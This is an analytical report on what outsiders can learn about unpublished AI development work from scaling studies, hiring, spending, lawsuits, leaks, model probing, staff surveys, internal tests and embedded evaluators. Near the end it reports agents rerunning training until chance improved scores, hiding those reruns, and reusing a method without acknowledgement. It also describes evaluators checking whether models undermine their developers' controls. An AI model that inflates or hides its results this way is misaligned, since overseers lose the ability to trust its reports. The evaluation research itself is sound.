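The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the gain. The total is less stable. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the ICML conference website gives it as 6,930, though the share is almost the same. The work also assumes that developers followed the scaling rules of their day, and many never said which rules they used.

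Researchers disagree somewhat about the smaller refinements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits a large part of the gains to methods that help at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* counts a method as compute-dependent only if it does little or no good at small scale. The transformer already beat the LSTM in the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so on their evidence it wouldn't count as compute-dependent, however much its advantage grew with scale.

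Outsiders can therefore repeat an experiment correctly and still miss most of its value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses a different version of the estimates, finds that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The public record is also much richer at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, contestants try to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and anyone can follow each record. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the speedrun, warns that the contest can't capture effects that depend on scale.

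Gundlach and colleagues think some methods may hurt in small trials but help in large ones, though they have no example. Their results also don't prove that secret methods matter most. The two largest known gains are public, since Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule. Secret methods could explain part of the 6.5-fold difference between their total and the earlier estimate, but so could better data or an error in the extrapolation. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning training became common.

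### What carries over to closed developers

Closed developers almost certainly face the same kinds of problem, because any company that trains on 100,000 chips will have broken machines, data to move and unstable runs. How their staff divide their time between these problems is much less certain.

The open-weight developers worked at a smaller scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about a sixth of the number OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, about a fiftieth. A closed developer may need far more automation to keep a run going, and may meet problems that don't arise on smaller clusters. It may also do less of some work, since DeepSeek had to get around the slow connections of its H800s while American companies could buy faster chips.

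Developers also differ in how much risk they take. Meta chose a conventional design for Llama 3, without a mixture of experts, to keep training stable, so a list of tasks from that report will understate the work that goes into trying out new architectures. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, both put new forms of attention into their largest models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 still trailed the best closed models by three to six months, so the closed developers may have been using methods that neither company knew.

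Open-weight developers also use similar training methods, which closed developers may not share. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one. Moonshot did the same with nine for K3, and the K2 Team merged five. Since these teams read each other's reports, the similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic works this way.

Even the best of these reports don't allow anyone to repeat the work. *Kimi K3* (Rots, 2026), an independent implementation of Moonshot's design, reproduced the model's parameter count to within 0.1%. But the main table in Moonshot's report left nine settings unspecified, so Rots had to choose a default for each, and he could not attempt the full training because Moonshot's data and internal tests are not public. A developer can also disclose less about a later model. DeepSeek gave the number of chips and the cost of the final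 run for V3, but its description of V4's training setup includes neither.

The division of work between people and AI is changing as well. Meta's staff wrote the OPT logbook before AI agents could take on much of this work. By 2026, two of the code repositories that Moonshot released with K3 were demonstrations written by K3, according to Diogenes and Oratis. A report from 2022 or 2024 can still show which jobs need doing, but it is a poor guide to how many of them a frontier developer now completes or gives to its models.

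## What hiring, spending, lawsuits and leaks reveal about closed developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish nothing about their best models as detailed as DeepSeek's reports. But they have to advertise jobs, raise money, answer lawsuits and sell access to their models, which leaves records outsiders can study.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements often name teams, tools and tasks that a system card leaves out, because applicants need to know what the work involves. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026).

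| Share of open roles, March 2026 (a year earlier) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 31% (17%) | 28% (18%) |
| Helping customers adopt AI, part of the row above | 11% (5%) | 17% (11%) |
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Designing AI chips | None | 3% |

DeepMind's job advertisements reveal little about sales, because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini, but they are more informative about new products. Nine of the openings were in robotics, and their descriptions suggest that DeepMind is building a humanoid robot.

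The research job descriptions are more useful than the shares. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds realistic settings in which models practise long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a group that trains models through self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. The GPT-6 Astra system card mentions none of these methods in its paragraph on training. The advertisements show that building environments is a separate job at Anthropic, and the company probably buys some of its environments.

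Job advertisements can also reveal a company's plans early. In March, Anthropic was looking for people to oversee the design and construction of data centres by outside partners. In October, it disclosed in its IPO filing that it planned to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Fortune).

A lack of job advertisements is much weaker evidence. Anthropic had no openings for chip designers in March, and Denain and Hutcheson took this to mean that it had no chip programme. By November The Information was reporting that Anthropic had a 15-person chip team, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic may have started the team after March, or it may have hired the staff without advertising. xAI was the only one of the four companies with openings for people to label training data, with 27, but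 the others also rely on human labelling and tend to outsource it or hire less visibly.

The shares can mislead because they describe the people a company is looking for, and its existing staff may be doing quite different work. Denain and Hutcheson point out that 20 openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet, and that one advertisement could lead to ten hires or none. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 21 chip openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, only about 50 of them in research.

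A count of job postings on a single day also gives too much weight to jobs that take a long time to fill. Suppose a company advertises ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month, and fills the research jobs in two weeks and the sales jobs in two months. On a typical day an outsider would see about five research openings and 20 sales openings. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which can correct this error because it shows when each posting appeared and disappeared. It still can't show whether anyone got the job.

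A company can also do more research without hiring more researchers, and its careers page would not show the increase. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026, looking mainly for constraints and plans. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so it was evidently still using Nvidia chips to serve them. In another posting, ByteDance gave priority to people who had worked with the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues'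 best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The postings can't settle this because they don't give the number of chips of each kind a company has.

They also found nothing about renting foreign cloud computers, a way around US export controls. Companies would have good reason not to mention this in public, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that they don't do it.

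Comparisons between countries depend heavily on how analysts treat missing information. In job advertisements, American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese developers asked for 1.6. When Wu and colleagues counted only the advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American average stayed the same. Chinese developers still asked for less experience, but almost half of the original gap came from counting advertisements without a figure as requiring zero years.

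### How developers divide their computing power

Spending gives a better idea of how much work is hidden. If a developer's final training runs cost much less than its research and training as a whole, most of the money must have gone to work that no model card describes.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using figures that the company had shown to investors and that reporters later saw. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers and $1 billion on research. The research figure was only part of the cost, because OpenAI's accounts spread it over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which put the full research cost at $2 billion and research and training together at $5 billion.

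Epoch then estimated what the released models had cost to train. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a range based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $400 million. Including the other models, the estimate for the final runs was roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

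The estimate is rough, since the lowest values for GPT-4.5 give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion. The conclusion is still fairly safe, because even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and training. Changing the accounting assumption to one year or three would put the share at about 12% or 8%.

In January 2026 the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their filings disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the cost of the models each company had released. They converted training compute into dollars as follows:

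cost = C ÷ (P × u × 3,600) × r

C is the training compute, P the number of operations a chip can do per second, u the share of that speed the run achieves, and r the hourly rental price of a chip. They assumed u was between 15% and 35% for pre-training and lower for reinforcement learning, and r was between $1.50 and $3.

DeepSeek published the cost of training V3, so the formula can be checked against it. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which its H800 chips can process at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the run achieved 25% of that speed at $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $4.8 million, compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

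| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs | Origin of the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Investor documents seen by reporters |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Stock exchange filing |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Stock exchange filing |

The Chinese spending figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from filings, but the cost of the final runs is still an estimate. The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

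The remaining money paid for failed experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. For OpenAI it came to about $4.5 billion, enough for 45,000 experiments at $100,000 each or 450 at $10 million each. The spending therefore shows that a great deal of work goes unreported, but not how many separate experiments or projects it includes.

The final runs' share of spending also understates their share of the operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail or researchers stop to find a fault. If OpenAI's experiments used the chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have paid for about 17.5% of the operations.

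Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments. A company that learns from publications, rumours or a rival's model which methods work should be able to spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share of compute it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

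The size of the final run can also mislead. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Anyone judging OpenAI's effort by its final runs would have wrongly concluded that it was doing less work.

More recent figures separate research from serving customers, but don't isolate the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, about 74% of its compute spending went to research and training. Because its reported compute bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, an even split would still have raised research and training spending from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

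Epoch AI used figures reported by The Information to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute spending in 2025. The company reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models and had revenue of $4.5 billion, with a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so serving would have cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. On these figures, research and training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending.

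Outsiders can check some of these press figures against Anthropic's filing. It lists 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, close to the reported $4.5 billion. It also lists $4.4 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, so the reported total of $6.8 billion would require about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That is plausible, because the figures in Sacra's profile imply about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $9.9 billion. That total covers more than serving customers, so it can't by itself show how much went on experiments.

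Outsiders can also estimate a developer's computing capacity from its electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales in each period and the power each type of chip needs. The result was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million. This agreement makes the estimates more credible, although the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024.

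The Anthropic estimate is less certain because it relies on a rival's claim. In a leaked memo, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may use cheaper chips or may have added most of its capacity late in the year, but says the memo could also be biased. Neither the capacity figure nor the cloud bill shows how Anthropic used its chips.

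### Court records

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. Most of this material stays confidential, and companies usually let opposing experts inspect training data only under strict conditions. The public sees what lawyers quote in open filings and what judges unseal or describe in their rulings. Outsiders can compare these disclosures with what the company had published.

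Copyright cases have revealed the most about how companies get their data. Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling on Anthropic found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. According to the ruling, Anthropic prepared books for training by choosing sets of them, removing repeated material such as headers and page numbers, and converting the text into tokens. Anthropic's model cards had summarized all of this in phrases such as public web text and non-public data from other companies.

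A similar case against Meta shows that a detailed technical report can omit a great deal. In its Llama 3 paper, Meta said very little about where its non-web training text came from. Documents unsealed in early 2025 showed that Meta staff had discussed downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library, and had worried about the legal risk.

Evidence about training data can disappear. In a letter unsealed in 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said that in 2022 the company had deleted the two book collections GPT-3 was trained on because it no longer used them, and that the two employees who had created them had left.

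Trade-secret cases show what companies think is worth protecting. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets for the benefit of China. The documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the company's networking hardware. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and know-how about building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied any interest in other laboratories' secrets. Much of what the companies were trying to protect was therefore engineering that open-weight reports describe at length, such as communication between chips, rather than new learning algorithms.

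Prosecutors and companies choose cases they can prove, and it is easier to prove that someone copied a file than that someone remembered which experiment failed, so these cases don't show that infrastructure is the most valuable secret. Companies also describe their secrets vaguely in public filings, since a full description would make them public. Copyright cases reveal a lot about books because authors sue over them, but almost nothing about reinforcement learning. The evidence also tends to concern models that are several years old, and a settlement such as Anthropic's can end a case before the rest comes out at trial.

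### The leaked account of GPT-4

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, the research firm SemiAnalysis published an account of how OpenAI had built it. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said they had gathered the information from many sources, which they did not name. They claimed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. They also argued that OpenAI was keeping the design private because rivals could replicate it, not because it endangered humanity.

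Patel and Wong argue, partly from public facts about speed, that GPT-4 could not have been a dense model with a trillion parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has to load all of them from memory each time. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would have to load two terabytes per token. Patel and Wong put a comfortable speed for users at about 33 tokens a second, which would need 67 terabytes a second. Eight H100 chips together can move only about 27, yet GPT-4 ran at a readable speed on older A100 chips, at a price of six cents per thousand tokens.

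The argument holds if GPT-4 had over a trillion parameters, but that figure depended on the anonymous sources. A much smaller dense model could also have run at that speed.

The full figures were behind a paywall, but summaries soon spread on social media. According to these, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts, with 16 experts of which each token used two. OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, using 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. About 280 billion parameters would have been active for each token, so the formula from the GPT-3 paper gives

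6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 70 times GPT-3's training compute. In 95 days, 25,000 A100s could do at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run would have achieved about a third of the chips' full speed. That is a realistic rate, near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, which makes careless invention unlikely. However, somebody could have calculated one figure from the others.

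The best-known outside support came in March 2024, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the company's annual conference that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's slides used a mixture-of-experts model of that size as an example. Nvidia supplied the chips and worked closely with OpenAI, so Huang could well have known. He could also have been repeating a number already circulating in the industry, in which case his remark adds no evidence. The mixture-of-experts design is probably right and the parameter count probably close. There is much less support for the size of the training set and the length of the run.

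Leaks are also selective, because sources pass on what they know and what people will pay to read. The summaries of the GPT-4 account included sizes, costs and the overall design, but much less about how OpenAI had chosen its data mix. An outsider with every figure above would still not have known how to filter the 13 trillion tokens.

### What a model's outputs reveal

Anyone who pays for a closed model can send it inputs and measure the outputs. In March 2024 two groups of researchers showed that users could learn a few facts about a model's design this way. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, then converts that list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores follow a pattern that depends on the length of the list, so a user who collected enough of them could work out that length. One group estimated it at about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo,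 compared with 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. OpenAI and Google responded by limiting what users could learn about the scores.

Such a measurement is precise but narrow. Open models with lists of that length often have about seven billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model with the same list length could have many times more. The scores would not show which data the model learned from or what its developer had tried before.

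Response times can also provide clues about a model's design. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long models took to begin answering as inputs got longer. The delay grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models, and almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Anthropic may therefore use a different form of attention, or it may have arranged its hardware to mask the extra computation.

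A model's output about its own identity can be misleading evidence of how it was trained. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's answers. Denain and Wu gave this little weight because the web now contains so much text written by Claude that a model could learn the name from ordinary pages.

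## What insiders and tests on internal work reveal

Spending figures and job advertisements show roughly how much work goes unpublished, but not what researchers at a closed developer do day to day. Some of those researchers have described their work in interviews and surveys. Developers also turn some of their unpublished work into tests for their models, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting a few outsiders work inside the companies.

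### What staff say about their work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, describes hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

The eight interviewees' work fell into six areas: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating with colleagues and studying other people's research. Six interviewees stressed how much depends on choosing the right question, but this seemed to take up little of their time. Engineering and debugging took far more. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

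People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task in itself, but two interviewees described running experiments as a serious challenge. One of the two kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. An interviewee told Owen that much of their work would never appear in a typical research paper because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another had to reverse-engineer the design of AI chips to write faster code for them. The reports on open-weight models describe similar work.

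A sample of eight people is too small to show how common each kind of work is, and Owen suggested, as a next step, measuring how much time researchers spend on each task. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Its staff drew the list from published literature and brainstorming, so it could easily omit tasks that never reach the literature. They asked readers to point out anything they had missed.

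*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) came closer to measuring the work itself. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and classified 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Of those surveyed, 55% said they used Claude every day for debugging, 42% to understand existing code and 37% to build new features. In the transcripts, the mix of tasks was changing quickly.

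| Claude Code transcripts at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Anthropic also broke the August transcripts down by team. Building new features accounted for 54.6% of the pre-training team's transcripts, and much of this was running extra experiments. The security team most often used Claude to understand code (48.9%). Anthropic did not disclose the subject or number of the pre-training experiments, but the extra experiments suggest that AI was already adding to unpublished work as well as speeding it up. Across the company, staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it.

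The study covers only work that people did with Claude, so it can't show how much they did on their own. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented, since 68 of the 132 respondents answered a general invitation and the other 64 were the 31% who replied to a direct message. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name, and people may flatter their employer's product when they aren't anonymous. On average, respondents thought Claude made them 50% more productive, but METR had earlier found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

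The table also gives only each kind of task's share of transcripts. If the total number of transcripts tripled over the six months, a kind of task whose share halved would still appear in 50% more transcripts.

The companies have made stronger claims since then. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging and optimising training systems to running experiments, according to The Decoder, a news site. Anthropic claimed in June 2026 that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. In the 2025 survey, more than half of its staff said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but the 2026 figure measures decisions rather than work. An agent may make hundreds of small choices while its supervisor makes one that settles the whole project, and a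 simple count would weight them all equally.

### Tests that developers build from private work

OpenAI has used two tests of this kind to judge whether its models could speed up its own research. In the first, the company restores its code to the state it was in before an employee's change and gives the model a written description of that change. The model edits the files, and hidden tests check whether the result works.

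The second test uses 20 problems that OpenAI's staff ran into during past research, such as an unexplained drop in performance, a strange training measurement or a subtle bug. Each one held up a major project for at least a day, and some affected large training runs. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to find the cause. Its answer is graded pass or fail.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model scored about 45% on the code changes and 2% on the research problems. It scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test made from real repairs to open-source software. There are only 20 research problems, so the 2% score is presumably an average over repeated attempts.

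OpenAI picked the problems behind the 2% result because they had held up its own staff for a day or more, so the result doesn't show how much harder private work is in general. The code changes are a fairer comparison, since both tests ask for ordinary software work. GPT-5 may have done worse on OpenAI's internal code because it was unfamiliar, whereas the open-source projects, and sometimes the repairs themselves, were on the public web, where any model could learn from them. OpenAI has briefly described both of its internal tests but has not released the problems, so outsiders can't check how typical they are of the company's work.

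Public scores have risen a great deal since then. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work, and that GPT-5.5 had already scored 88.0. Yet in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI has defined that threshold as, roughly, a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. A public score in the high eighties does not show whether a model has reached it.

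Anthropic's models soon became too good at its internal research tasks for the tasks to measure further progress. One task is to speed up the code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speedup would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 16.5-fold six months later. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated tests saturated and relied more on its staff's opinions. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and none thought so.

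In April, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its judgement of Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists or engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic added that early claims of large gains from the model had not held up. Its best evidence about private work was therefore its staff's experience, which is the evidence outsiders find hardest to check.

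Tasks from inside a company can be much harder or much easier than public ones. When a model is speeding up a program, it can measure its progress and try any number of times. On OpenAI's research problems, it has no such measure until it has found the cause of the problem.

### Outside tests on work the models had not seen

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The SDPO paper was public, but the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen it in training and had no internet access during the test. Each model had a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, equivalent to eight GPUs running for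 about 16 days.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and was partly outside the task's scope. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part within scope, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than a typical run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A company whose agents behave like this needs people to check their results, and papers rarely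 describe that work either.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but neither matched the original. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. If carrying out a known idea is this hard for agents, a rival that leaves the work to them doesn't immediately get the full benefit of a published method.

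Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike its training data. For each paper, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 in credits to run the model, and separate computing credits, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had written the original papers gave one of Claude's papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

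The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors had expected some that the agents could not fix. In 2024, only Owen's two most optimistic interviewees predicted that agents would carry out experiments from a plain description, and they expected it to take five years.

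The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their credit for running the model unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failings.

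This is early evidence from two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. The reviews were so negative that a blind grader would probably have rejected the papers too, but two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail across a whole field.

Agents do far better when a public task comes with a score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts how many steps a small model needs to reach a fixed error. The agents' starting point took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues count this among the tests where agents have beaten human experts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, that public models usually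 match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. The length of task they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

These results fit the idea that public tests overstate the models' abilities, but they don't prove it. The public tests are scored automatically and the unseen questions were mostly open-ended, so either the unfamiliarity or the format of the questions could explain the gap. SDPO is a partial exception, because the agents failed even though that task had a score. But that task also called for a different kind of work. Agents had improved small training programs many times by making one adjustment after another, whereas Owen and Bye wanted an invention.

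*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers a better comparison, since its tasks came from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of public benchmarks with almost equal scores, but they were 17 points apart on the work tasks. A public index can therefore be misleading about both how well models do private work and which of them does it better. However, Epoch AI's everyday work is not much like pre-training a model.

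Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined score. If it is mostly improving scores, the public tests may be a reasonable guide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access to a company's internal work could in principle answer that question, and METR has had the most access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

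METR also examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR (2026) published two versions of the review and explained how they differed.

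This arrangement depends on documents the company chooses to hand over, but an evaluator who works in the building can ask a researcher what happened last week. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

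Agreeing on what the evaluators could publish was harder. According to two people who knew about the talks, cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October because they feared that the findings would expose trade secrets or that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

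Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before decided what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that, according to Stan, lets evaluators publish even confidential details without the company's consent. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, and the contract may be unusual.

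Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's position is somewhat weaker, because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI behaviour. The terms cover the scope of each project, a secure workplace on site, disputes, conversations with employees, and "cool off" periods. The table gives the main terms of three of the arrangements.

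| Evaluator | Company | Length and staff | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Access much like an employee's | Its own reports. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Its findings and the limits on its work. OpenAI can redact secrets and ask for delays |
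| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Its findings. OpenAI can redact secrets and ask for delays |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as essential. This right is valuable because a reader who knows that evaluators could not see pre-training, for example, will not mistake their silence about it for a finding of no problems.

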